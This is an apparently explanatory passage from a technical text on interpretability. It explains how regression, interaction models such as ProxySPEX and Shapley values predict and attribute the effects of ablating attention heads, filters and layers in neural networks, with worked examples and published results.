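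With fewer masks than heads, ordinary least squares has infinitely many perfect fits. Bair and colleagues choose among the possible fits with the Lasso, a regression that charges for every nonzero coefficient. They number the heads the other way round, with 1 for ablated, so in the notation used here the Lasso minimises

(1/2M) Σ_k [ f(m_k) − β − Σ_j x_j (1 − m_kj) ]² + λ Σ_j |x_j|.

The index k now runs over the M masks. β is the predicted accuracy of the intact model, x_j is the predicted change in accuracy from ablating head j, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which pushes small coefficients to exactly zero. The heads with the most negative x_j are the ones to investigate.

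If every head is off with probability 0.02, a given head has a 13% chance of never being off in 100 masks. In a model with 1,024 heads, the regression would have no information on about 136 of them. Bair and colleagues therefore draw balanced masks, in which every head is off roughly equally often.

They compared the method with two direct searches on Llama-3.1-8B. The full greedy search ablates each of the 1,024 heads in turn, leaves the most damaging one ablated, and repeats this until it has chosen five heads. The one-pass version takes the five most damaging heads from the first round. Each evaluation tests the model on many questions (100 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems). The table gives the fall in performance, in points, after removing the five chosen heads, with the number of evaluations in brackets.

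| Task | Full greedy search | One pass | Lasso, independent masks | Lasso, balanced masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 55.4 (5,120) | 47.9 (1,024) | 39.5 (200) | 48.4 (100) |
| Writing code | 20.0 (5,120) | 17.0 (1,024) | 9.4 (200) | 16.0 (200) |
| Swearing | 87.5 (5,120) | 59.9 (1,024) | 85.4 (400) | 85.4 (200) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 (5,120) | 43.4 (1,024) | 28.3 (100) | 34.5 (100) |

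On GSM8K, the method used 100 evaluations to find five heads whose removal lowered accuracy from 78.5% to 30.1%. The one-pass search did equally well but needed ten times as many evaluations. Removing five random heads lowered accuracy by only about 6 points. Removing the five heads the method found lowered the model's scores on general language tests by 1.1 points. The full greedy search found more damaging sets on all four tasks, perhaps because it measures each new head with the earlier ones removed and can therefore find heads that compensate for them.

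However, the figure of 48.4 is from a single run. Over three random seeds, the average fall with 100 evaluations was 40.6 points, with a standard deviation of 6.8, which is worse than the one-pass search. The method needed 300 evaluations to reach an average of 52.4. At that level it still saves more than two thirds of the evaluations, but not the nine tenths that the best-known comparison suggests.

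The count also excludes the search for good settings. Bair and colleagues tried several numbers of masks and ablation fractions for each task and kept the combination whose top heads did the most damage. They suggest starting with 100, 200 or 300 masks and fractions of 1%, 2% or 5%. Trying all nine combinations with new masks takes 1,800 evaluations, more than the one-pass search. The method saves evaluations for someone who already knows which settings work or can reuse masks across settings.

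Removing the top-ranked head alone accounted for 28.1 of the 48.4 points lost, which gives some support to the sparsity assumption. Additivity is harder to defend. Bair and colleagues found that removing either of two heads in the same model's second layer lowered mathematics scores by 81 points and damaged most other tasks too. If each of these heads is off in two of 100 masks, the model has almost no accuracy left to lose in about four masks, whichever other heads are off. A head whose removal is harmless can then look important because it is off in one of those masks. Bair and colleagues removed general-purpose heads like these two from their lists by hand, so a user should look for such heads before trusting the rest of the ranking.

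Another group, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), later used the method in *See What I See, Know What I Think* to choose which stored attention data one copy of Qwen3-4B should pass to another after reading a question. They fitted the predictor to 200 random masks, each ablating about 5% of the model's 1,152 heads, and used the coefficients to rank 288 groups of stored data. When the second copy could also read the question and received only 50 groups, it solved 87.6% of GSM8K problems with the selected groups and 60.5% with random ones. With only 10 groups, selected and random ones did about equally well. They treat the additive fit as a way to rank groups and do not assume that heads act independently. Their test supports using the fit for ranking, but it does not show that the predicted effects are accurate.

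### Choosing the fraction, the number of masks and the penalty

The fraction of components ablated when fitting the predictor should be close to the fraction ablated when using it. Shah and colleagues fitted one set of coefficients for the ResNet-50 with 5% of its filters off and another with 10% off. The 5% set was more accurate for small ablations and the 10% set for large ones, as expected from the derivation above.

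Ablating too large a fraction of components stops the network from working, which leaves the remaining components with nothing to affect. Shah and colleagues checked for this before fitting the predictor, by measuring accuracy at each fraction and the correlation between outputs before and after ablation. Removing 15% of components lowered accuracy significantly in both ResNets but not in the vision transformer, so the limit depends on the network. It also depends on the ablation method. When they halved the activations of the CIFAR-10 model's filters instead of zeroing the weights, the correlation between predicted and measured margins stayed above 0.75 for most fractions from 1% to 40%.

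Kim and colleagues tried fractions from 12.5% to 87.5% and found that a much higher fraction worked best. Fractions above 50% gave better rankings, meaning fewer heads were enough to restore the answer. Their ablation removes only what a head reads from the image, so the model can still process the question with most heads affected. They also wanted to know which heads can restore an answer, and ablating a high fraction shows what a head adds when most others are missing.

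Too low a fraction hides backups, sometimes with no sign of trouble. In the running example, A and B are both off in a quarter of masks when p is one half, but in only one mask in 100 when p is 0.1. With 100 masks at 0.1, the two have a 37% chance of never being off together. The regression then returns coefficients of 0, 0 and 2 and fits the data perfectly. These coefficients could easily fit another 100 masks drawn the same way just as well. If backups are likely, adding some masks at a high fraction is worthwhile, as Aharonov-Barki and colleagues did when they combined light and heavy lesions. Mixing fractions makes components more likely to be off together, so the simple formula for a coefficient no longer holds exactly.

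Whether M masks are enough depends mainly on how often each component is off, which is about p × M times. Each filter was off about 5,000 times for COAR on the ResNet-50, while each head was off only about twice for Bair and colleagues on GSM8K. Two ablations per head can be enough to pick out a few heads with very large effects, but not to estimate the others reliably. One check is to refit the regression on half the masks. If the coefficients and the correlation on new masks hardly change, more runs will not help, and any remaining error is probably due to interactions.

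A penalty is necessary when there are fewer masks than components, and often useful when there are only a few times as many masks as components. The Lasso suits tasks where few components matter. Kim and colleagues instead used the elastic net, which adds a penalty on the squared coefficients and tends to spread weight over components whose effects are hard to separate. This fits their finding that many heads contribute.

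The effect of the penalty also depends on the ablation fraction. With independent masks and plenty of data, the Lasso shrinks every coefficient towards zero by λ/(p(1 − p)), stopping at zero. In the running example, with λ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the coefficients fall from 3, 3 and 2 to 2.6, 2.6 and 1.6. At p = 0.1 the reduction is 1.11, which sets the coefficients of A and B to zero and leaves C's at 0.89. A low fraction and a strong penalty both favour components that act alone.

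The appropriate size of λ depends on the units of the output. Writing accuracy as a percentage instead of a fraction multiplies every effect by 100, so λ must also be 100 times larger to select the same heads. Bair and colleagues used 0.01 and Chen and colleagues used 0.0001, but these values may not suit other tasks. A safer approach is to try several values, keep the one that best predicts a set of masks left out of the fit, and measure the predictor's final accuracy on a further set that was not used to choose λ.

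## Adding interactions between components

A sum of separate scores is accurate only if each component contributes the same amount regardless of which others are present. In the running example, this holds for C but not for the substitutes A and B. A predictor can represent these interactions by adding terms for combinations of components, but it can include only a few of the possible combinations.

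### Backups and partners

Adding up the effects of removing components one at a time underestimates their joint effect when they back each other up, but overestimates it when the output needs both of them. Suppose the output were y = 6ab + 2c. Removing A would lower it by 6, and so would removing B, but removing both would also lower it by 6, not 12.

If each component is off half the time, a linear regression gives A, B and C coefficients of 3, 3 and 2 in both networks. Only the intercept differs, at 1.5 for the backups and −1.5 for the partners.

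Testing components one at a time reveals only one of the two patterns, depending on the starting point. Removing A from the intact network does not reveal a backup for A, and restoring A to a fully ablated network does not reveal a partner that A needs. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, used patching to rank the attention heads of GPT-2 small both ways. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 on a grammar task where the two prompts differed by one word, but 0.509 on a version of the name task with less similar prompts. On that same version, the correlation for GPT-2 medium was 0.15.

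They also prove that the interaction between a component and the rest of the network cannot exceed the product of three quantities: how far the change of prompt moves the component's activation, how far it moves everything else, and how sharply the output curves as the activations change. Scoring components separately is therefore safest when patching between nearly identical prompts.

### Self-repair

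Later layers often change their outputs after an ablation and offset part of its effect, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, the researchers computed the direct effect, which is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. They then replaced that output with the layer's outputs on 15 other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

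For most layers and prompts, an ablation did less damage than the direct effect suggests, although it should do at least as much, since it also deprives later layers of information. In the examples examined closely, one later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Some later MLP layers that normally lower the top answer's logit lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was also fairly regular. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the response.

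Wang and colleagues suggested that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables units. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so it must have another cause there.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head removes its direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They ablated each head of Pythia-1B by resampling, across a million tokens, and repeated the test on other models. They averaged each head's self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, to see what happened when the head mattered.

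Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, the later components overcompensated and the prediction improved. The neurons responsible also varied. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair. An interaction fitted on one prompt may therefore be of little use on another.

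Part of the repair comes from rescaling. A transformer divides its running sum by a measure of the sum's size before converting it into logits. Removing a head's output usually makes the sum smaller, so the other contributions are slightly larger after the division. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response on the true-or-false task.

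*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja et al., 2026) compares self-repair in six Pythia models on the name task. It ablates the heads that retrieve the right name and compares the models at the point where this removes 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it lost. The largest, with 12 billion, restored only about 0.12. Other heads normally suppress the retrieved name by about 1.1 logits in the small model and 0.2 in the large one, so the small model can recover much more when that suppression is lifted. Self-repair may therefore be a smaller problem in larger models, though this evidence covers only one task.

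Suppression produces an interaction even when the later component responds in exact proportion to the earlier one. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that subtracts 0.7x in response. With switches a and b, the output is

y = xa − 0.7x·ab.

Removing the first component lowers the output by 0.3x, and removing the second raises it by 0.7x. Adding these effects predicts a rise of 0.4x from removing both, but the output falls by 0.3x. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* found that 68 of 81 neurons and other small units responded roughly in proportion to an earlier signal, and 52 of them opposed it. Dormant backups switching on and existing suppression weakening both give a negative coefficient on ab, so a predictor of ablations doesn't need to distinguish between them.

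Interactions of this kind may be most common between neighbouring layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even without ablation. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of adjacent layers was about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated). Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. GPT-2, the source of much of the evidence on backups, did not show the pattern.

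### The missing term and its cost

Multiplying out the running example gives

y = 6a + 6b + 2c − 6ab.

A regression can represent this with an added column for the product ab. It then returns an intercept of 0 and coefficients of 6, 6, 2 and −6, and predicts all eight outputs exactly. The coefficients no longer depend on the ablation fraction, but A's coefficient of 6 is now what A adds when B is off. A's single effect is 6 − 6 = 0.

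Some masks must turn off both A and B. Otherwise, ab always equals a + b − 1, so the regression cannot determine the coefficient of ab.

Any function of a mask has an exact formula of this kind, with one coefficient for every possible set of components. The number of sets grows very quickly. For 1,000 heads, it is:

| Terms | Number |
|---|---|
| Single heads | 1,000 |
| Pairs | 499,500 |
| Triples | 166,167,000 |
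| Sets of four | 41,417,124,750 |
| All sets | about 10^301 |

Butler and colleagues needed 1.7 seconds to test one mask on an 8-billion-parameter model. At that speed, ablating every pair of components once would take almost ten days, and ablating every triple about nine years.

If the researcher already knows the main components, *Conditional Co-Ablation* offers a method that takes much less compute. It compares each candidate's effect before and after removing the main components. The difference equals the sum of the interactions, of every order, that link the candidate to the removed set. In the running example, B's effect is 0 with A present and 6 with A removed, so the interaction is 6. For N candidates, this takes about 2N runs.

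In GPT-2 small, removing three heads that copy the right name, along with eight known backup heads, did 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each of the 11 alone. The choice of the first three heads matters, because after removing other sets of three whose removal did similar damage, the ranking of the eight backups was no better than guessing.

### Finding the important interactions

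Butler and colleagues' method, ProxySPEX, does not require knowing the main components in advance. It searches the results of random masks for large interactions, on the assumption that there are only a few.

It describes the output with a Fourier representation, which replaces each 1 or 0 in the mask with a sign: −1 for a component that stays and +1 for an ablated one. The output is then a sum of products of signs, each multiplied by a coefficient. With signs s_A, s_B and s_C, the running example becomes

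y = 5.5 − 1.5 s_A − 1.5 s_B − s_C − 1.5 s_A s_B.

Five of the eight possible coefficients are nonzero. If every mask is equally likely, the square of each coefficient other than the constant is the variance its term explains. The single-component terms explain 2.25 + 2.25 + 1 = 5.5 out of a total of 7.75, or 71%. This equals the R² of the linear fit at an ablation fraction of one half, so the missing 29% comes from the interaction between A and B.

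An earlier method, SPEX, searched for these coefficients directly, but needed about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs and interactions of up to five. ProxySPEX reaches similar accuracy with about a tenth as many runs, using the following steps:

1. **Sample masks.** Switch each component off with probability one half, run the model and record the output.
2. **Fit trees.** Train gradient-boosted decision trees to predict the output from the mask. Each tree asks a series of questions such as "is A on?" and gives a number at the end. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it.
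3. **Extract the Fourier coefficients.** Compute them exactly from the trees, without running the model again, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in two tests on text and images.
4. **Refit if useful.** Run a regression on the selected terms, and keep its coefficients if they predict better in cross-validation.

The third step works upwards from the end of each branch. Suppose C is on, and a tree predicts 8 if A is on, 8 if only B is on, and 2 if both are off. At the question about B, the average of the two predictions is (2 + 8)/2 = 5, and half their difference is (2 − 8)/2 = −3. So the tree predicts 5 − 3s_B when A is off and 8 when A is on. The average of the two expressions is 6.5 − 1.5s_B. Half their difference, multiplied by s_A, is −1.5s_A − 1.5s_A s_B. Their sum matches the formula above with C on.

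Trees suit this task because they build up an interaction one component at a time. Butler and colleagues' main assumption is that important interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a large set of components has a large coefficient, its subsets usually do too. They measure this with the direct subset rate. For each of the k largest coefficients, they remove each component from its set in turn and compute the share of the resulting sets whose coefficients are also among the k largest. The rate is the average of these shares. In the running example, with k = 5, it is 100%.

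The rate stayed above 80% on 20 samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task, measured after running SPEX until its R² exceeded 0.9. However, the units in these tests were words and image patches, so the result only indirectly supports using the method on attention heads.

A network can also have interactions without a hierarchy. Suppose the output is 6 when exactly one of A and B is on, and 0 otherwise. Switching A on adds 6 when B is off and subtracts 6 when B is on, so A has no effect on average, and neither does B. A tree that chooses one split at a time therefore gains nothing from splitting on either first. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness when their trees performed worse on artificial functions built from random five-element sets with no important subsets.

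### Choosing what to remove

With a linear predictor, choosing which components to keep only requires sorting the coefficients, but interactions make this unreliable. Suppose we want to keep two of the three components in the running example. The linear coefficients are 3, 3 and 2, so sorting selects A and B, which gives an output of 6, while keeping A and C gives 8.

ProxySPEX makes the choice by integer programming, a method for finding the best combination of whole-number decisions under stated limits. It first converts the Fourier terms back into products such as −6ab, then replaces each product with a new variable. For the pair A and B, the variable z must be 0 or 1 and satisfy

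z ≤ a, z ≤ b, and z ≥ a + b − 1.

These conditions force z to equal 1 when both components stay and 0 otherwise. The program then maximises 6a + 6b + 2c − 6z subject to a + b + c = 2 and finds one of the two best answers, A and C or B and C. Because the predictor has few terms, solving the program takes negligible time compared with running the model.

### Pruning attention heads

Butler and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 231 multiple-choice questions about American history from the MMLU benchmark. They studied layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 as three separate groups, each with 96 heads. For each group, they drew 5,000 random masks and measured accuracy on the first 120 questions, which took about two and a half hours on one GPU.

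They then used the predictor to choose which heads to keep at three levels of pruning, and tested the pruned models on the remaining 111 questions. ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than the Lasso, the linear method from the previous section, in every layer group and at every pruning level. It also beat the best of 5,000 random masks of the same size, selected by their accuracy on the first 120 questions. The Lasso and ProxySPEX used the same number of masks, so the interactions are the most likely reason for the difference between them. With 111 test questions, a single answer changes accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

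Interactions between heads in the same layer accounted for a larger share of the variance in the later groups. The procedure itself created some of this interaction. After ablating heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the rest of the layer's output to compensate, doubling it if half the heads remained, so each head's contribution depended on how many others in its layer were on. Because they did this at every depth, the scaling does not obviously explain the increase.

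### A linear fit over the whole model

Bair and colleagues later compared ProxySPEX with their compressed sensing method, which has no interaction terms. They used each method to select five heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal would damage the model's performance on mathematics. The table gives the change in scores, in percentage points, after removing the five heads each method selected.

| Method | Heads searched | Evaluations | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General tests |
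|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | 96 | 500 | −41.9 | −61.2 | +4.7 |
| Compressed sensing | 1,024 | 300 | −41.1 | −61.2 | −1.1 |
| Compressed sensing | 1,024 | 100 | −34.1 | −46.1 | −1.0 |

The linear method reduced mathematics performance about as much with 300 evaluations as ProxySPEX did with 500, while searching more than ten times as many heads. The linear method is the better choice for finding a few heads with large separate effects. But the comparison does not show that interactions are unimportant, or which method would perform better under equal conditions.

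The unequal search spaces could favour either method. ProxySPEX searched only layers 14 to 16, which appear to contain the two most important mathematics heads, L15H13 and L16H21. Removing those two heads lowers the GSM8K score by about 35 points, so the restriction made the hardest part of the search easier. But it also prevented ProxySPEX from choosing useful heads in other layers.

ProxySPEX was probably at a disadvantage because it had few evaluations to learn from. Bair and colleagues gave it 500 because of limited compute, while Butler and colleagues had used 5,000 for each group of 96 heads. Trees need enough examples to separate real interactions from chance, and nobody has reported how ProxySPEX performs on this task with 5,000 evaluations.

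The difference of 0.8 points on GSM8K is also too small to matter. With 300 evaluations, the linear method's average fall over three seeds was 52.4 points, which differs by more than 11 points from its result in this comparison. A fairer test would give both methods the same 96 heads and the same number of runs, and repeat each several times.

The task also differs from Butler and colleagues' experiment, which removed five heads from 1,024. Removing so few heads leaves most possible backups in place, and two heads with large single effects can account for most of the damage. ProxySPEX beat the Lasso when pruning a large share of the heads in a layer. Interactions should matter much more in that task, because it often removes a component together with its backup.

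### When interaction terms are worth fitting

It is sensible to fit a linear model first because it shows how much variation is left for interactions to explain. Kim and colleagues' regressions for image questions had an average R² above 0.77 on new masks, so interactions could add at most 0.23 on average. For Shah and colleagues' ImageNet classifier, the linear fit explained about 42% of the variation, which leaves much more for interactions to explain.

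Fitting interactions also requires enough masks in which the relevant components are off together. With 5,000 masks and an ablation fraction of one half, a given pair is off together in about 1,250 masks and a given triple in about 625. At a fraction of 0.05, these counts fall to about 12 and less than one.

Interaction terms therefore need a high ablation fraction, but ablating half the heads in a whole language model may stop it from working at all. Working on a few layers at a time avoids this, because half the heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B is only 48 of the model's 1,024 heads, or about 5%. However, the predictor then cannot find backups outside those layers. If a head in layer 15 has its backup in layer 20, a search of layers 14 to 16 never ablates both together, so the layer 15 head may look safe to remove.

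## Dividing joint effects with Shapley values

Interaction terms can describe a joint effect exactly, but researchers often want one score per component, for example to rank the components. Substitutes such as A and B in the running example are hard to score this way, because each has a single effect of 0 but together they supply 6 units. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to share a group's winnings among its members, gives a rule for splitting the 6 units between A and B.

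### Averaging over orders

Start with every component ablated, switch them on one at a time, and record how much each adds to the output. The amount depends on which others are already on, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. Three components have six orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 2 |
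| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The Shapley values are 3, 3 and 2, which sum to the full output of 8. The single effects, or leave-one-out scores, are 0, 0 and 2.

The same average has a formula. Let S be any set of components that leaves out component i, |S| its size, and f(S) the output with only S switched on. Then

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ].

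The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For A, the empty set and {B, C} each have weight 1/3, while {B} and {C} each have weight 1/6. A adds 6 to the empty set and to {C}, so its Shapley value is 6/3 + 6/6 = 3.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied this rule to image classifiers and justified it by four properties, or axioms:

- The values sum to the difference in output between the intact network and the fully ablated one.
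- A component that never changes the output, whatever else is on, gets zero.
- Two components that always have the same effect get the same value.
- If the output is the sum of two measures, each component's value is the sum of its values for the two.

They also prove that no other rule satisfies all four axioms. The running example, whose output is 6a + 6b + 2c − 6ab, shows why. The last axiom allows each term to be divided separately. Components missing from a term get none of it, and those in it are interchangeable, so they share its coefficient equally. A gets 6 from 6a and −3 from −6ab, which again makes 3. Every function of a mask can be written as a sum of such terms, so the axioms always determine each component's share.

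### The link with regression

The Banzhaf value averages the same gains but gives every set S equal weight:

β_i = (1 / 2^(N−1)) Σ_S [ f(S and i) − f(S) ].

A component's Banzhaf value is its regression coefficient at an ablation fraction of one half, where every setting of the other components is equally likely. An ordinary regression on uniform masks therefore estimates Banzhaf values.

In the running example, the Banzhaf values are also 3, 3 and 2. Butler and colleagues' conversion formulas show that the two kinds of value can differ only when three or more components interact. Suppose the output is 8 if A, B and C are all on and 0 otherwise. Each component's Shapley value is 8/3, and the three sum to 8. Each Banzhaf value is 2, because turning a component on adds 8 for only one of the four subsets of the other two, so the three sum to 6.

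A component's Shapley value is also the average of its regression coefficient over all ablation fractions from 0 to 1. This follows from giving each component a random arrival time between 0 and 1. When component i arrives at time t, each of the others is still missing with probability 1 − t, as in a random mask with that ablation fraction. In the running example, A's coefficient at fraction p is 6p, which averages 3.

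### Estimating the values

The 144 heads of GPT-2 small can be ordered in about 10^250 ways, so researchers sample orders. Permutation sampling draws a random order, switches the components on (or off) one by one, and averages each component's gain over many orders. For N components, each order takes about N runs and gives one gain per component. In the running example, each order gives A a gain of either 0 or 6, so the estimate after 100 orders has a standard error of 0.3.

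KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017 to score input features such as words or image regions, uses a regression instead. It fits the usual sum of coefficients but requires the prediction to be exact when everything is on and when everything is off. It weights every other mask by

(N − 1) / [ C(N, s) × s × (N − s) ],

where s is the number of components on and C(N, s) is the number of masks of that size. For 1,000 components, the masks with a single component on have a combined weight of 1, while all those with 500 on have a combined weight of 0.004. With every mask included, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, and with a sample of masks they are estimates.

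### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier, using its accuracy on batches of 128 images as the output. They ablated filters by fixing them at their mean output and removed them in random order, with two shortcuts:

- **Early stopping.** Once accuracy falls below a threshold, they end the order and count the remaining filters' gains as zero. Removing about 10% of the filters at random is enough to break the network, so this avoids about 90% of the runs.
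- **Adaptive sampling.** They wanted only the 100 most important filters, so they kept a confidence interval for each filter's value and stopped sampling those clearly above or below the 100th-largest. On SqueezeNet, a network with 2,976 filters, this took 8.7% of the samples that plain permutation sampling needed, and the two sets of values had a rank correlation of 0.988.

Even so, Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each.

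Early stopping also shows that the Shapley values mostly reflect light ablations, although the formula covers every fraction of filters removed. Accuracy is close to zero once 10% of the filters are gone, so nearly all the gains come from ablations smaller than that. The ranking should therefore resemble that of regression coefficients fitted to ablations of a few per cent of the filters.

Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Ghorbani and Zou also estimated values for single classes, such as zebras. For the four classes they present, removing the filters with the highest values hurt recognition more than removing those with the highest leave-one-out scores.

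They then used the values to repair models. A SqueezeNet trained to classify gender correctly classified only 54.7% of Black women's faces, and removing the filters with the most negative values raised this to 81.9%. In Inception-v3, removing 16 filters that an adversarial attack exploited cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, although an attacker who knew about the change could design a new attack. The table compares these results with those of neuron conductance, a gradient-based score that took about as long to compute.

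| Test | Neuron Shapley | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to reduce Inception-v3 to guessing | 30 | about 60 |
| Accuracy on carousels after removing the top 10 filters | 20% | 64% |
| Gender classifier's average accuracy after repair (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy on clean images after removing the attacked filters (74% before) | 67% | 53.2% |

These are real ablations, mostly measured on images not used in the estimates, so they are good evidence for the ranking. They do not test whether several filters' values add up to the drop from removing those filters together.

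### Using a predictor to fill in missing ablations

*Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which computes Shapley values from experiments that disable several parts of a network at once. If some combinations of disabled parts haven't been measured, a predictor trained on the measured ones estimates their results. The paper demonstrated the method on a model of a biological neural circuit and on data from experiments that temporarily deactivated brain regions. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) extended it to simulated agents' controllers with up to 100 neural elements.

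*Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) applied this approach to laser ablations in the worm *C. elegans*. Eight pairs of sensory neurons can be ablated in 256 combinations, and earlier experimenters had tested 31 of them. The predictor explained 65–80% of the variance in held-out measurements, depending on which chemical the worms were seeking. One pair had a negative Shapley value, meaning worms found the chemical more easily on average without it.

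Kaufman and colleagues argue that the Shapley values should be more accurate than the individual predictions, because averaging over many predictions cancels their errors. Averaging cancels random errors but not systematic ones. If the training data for a linear predictor of the running example never has A and B off together, the Shapley values computed from its predictions are 0, 0 and 2, however many orders are averaged.

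*Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) applies much the same method to the layers of language models. The researchers remove random sets of layers, measure the perplexity (how badly the model predicts text), and train a small two-layer network to predict the result from which layers were removed. They use its predictions to estimate each layer's average gain, then delete the layers with the lowest values. With 12 of its 32 layers removed, LLaMA-2-7B had a perplexity of 38.1 on the WikiText2 test, against 58.1 for the best competing method. On LLaMA-3-8B, the method did worse than the best competitor on the same test, with a perplexity of 304.5 against 126.9.

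### Other uses in language models

Ablating most of a language model leaves nothing useful to measure. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore calculates each layer's value by switching only that layer and its neighbours on and off, with the others left intact. With groups of five layers, a 32-layer model needs 512 combinations instead of 4.3 billion. However, the values may not sum to the model's full performance, and the method misses layers outside the group that can compensate for a layer's removal. Sun and colleagues use the values to prune fewer weights from important layers. With 70% of weights removed, LLaMA-7B's perplexity was 15.10, compared with 18.42 when all layers were pruned equally. This supports treating layers differently, but a simpler score might have helped as much.

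Exact Shapley values can be computed when there are few parts. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides an attention head's importance among its queries, keys and values, the three sets of numbers that determine where the head attends and what it passes on. Each set can come from the clean or the corrupted prompt, so computing the exact values takes only eight combinations.

*Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units* (Dixit, 2025) extends Keinan and colleagues' analysis to outputs with many parts. The method gives each unit a separate value for every pixel, token or logit in the output. The same ablations can be used to compute all of these values, since each run produces the whole output. The paper applies the method to networks as large as Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with 256 experts (subnetworks, only a few of which process each token).

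Some scores have the form of a Shapley value but don't measure ablations. *SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) also scores experts, but defines the worth of a set of experts as the number of times the model selects exactly that set. It estimates what a set would be worth without one member by counting how many of the selected sets contain the remaining members. The scores can guide pruning, but they describe how the model uses its experts, and a frequently used expert could still have a good substitute.

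### Training a network to output Shapley values

The methods above start from scratch for each new input. Amortised estimation spreads the cost by training a network on many inputs, after which it can estimate the values for a new one in a single pass. FastSHAP, a method for input features, trains the network as follows:

1. Pick an input and a random mask, using KernelSHAP's weights.
2. Run the original model on the masked input.
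3. Add up the network's values for the features left on, and compare the sum with the measured change from the fully masked output.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared difference, and repeat.

The training doesn't require known Shapley values, because the Shapley values for each input are the ones that minimise this error. FastSHAP can also adjust the network's values to sum to the correct total by sharing any shortfall equally. If the network gave 2, 2 and 1 for the running example, the sum would be 3 short of 8, and adding 1 to each would give 3, 3 and 2.

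Later methods instead train on noisy estimates of the values that take little computation, such as those from a few random orders. A single order would give A a target of 0 or 6, never 3, but a network that minimises squared error learns the average of its targets, so the targets have to be right on average. Early stopping biases them slightly because it replaces small gains with zeros, and the network would learn that bias.

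FastSHAP's results are for input features, and the work on noisy targets also covers scoring training examples. Neither shows that the approach works for a network's internal components. For Shah and colleagues' larger image classifier, the network that predicts the Shapley values would have to output 22,720 values per image.

### Fair division or prediction

Kaufman and colleagues argue that game theory is better suited to assigning contributions than methods that minimise prediction error, because the axioms give a unique answer. But the axioms govern how to divide a total, and none of them requires the values to predict the effect of any particular ablation. Component A has a Shapley value of 3, yet removing it alone changes nothing. A fourth component that always added 3 to the output would have the same value, but removing it would lower the output by 3.

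*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap for input features by masking random parts of texts and comparing predicted with actual outputs. Its interaction model was up to about 20% more accurate than methods that give each feature one score, including Shapley values. Butler and colleagues add that Shapley-based scores had an R² below 0, meaning that predicting the average output every time would have been more accurate. The Lasso, which also gives each feature one score, did much better.

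The running example shows how this can happen. Adding up the Shapley values of the components that stay on gives an R² of 0.42 over the eight masks, while the regression has the same coefficients and an R² of 0.71. They differ only in the intercept, which is 1.5 in the regression and 0 in the Shapley version, because the Shapley predictions must be exact when all components are off and when all are on. If the output is 8 when all three components are on and 0 otherwise, the Shapley version's R² is −0.9. Tests on uniform masks also favour regression because it finds the sum of scores that best fits those masks.

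Defenders can reply that a Shapley value is a share of the total effect, not a forecast of one ablation. Leave-one-out correctly predicts the effect of removing A but doesn't show what A and B supply together. The Shapley values of 3, 3 and 2 are more useful for finding the components behind a behaviour, and Ghorbani and Zou's removal tests support this use.

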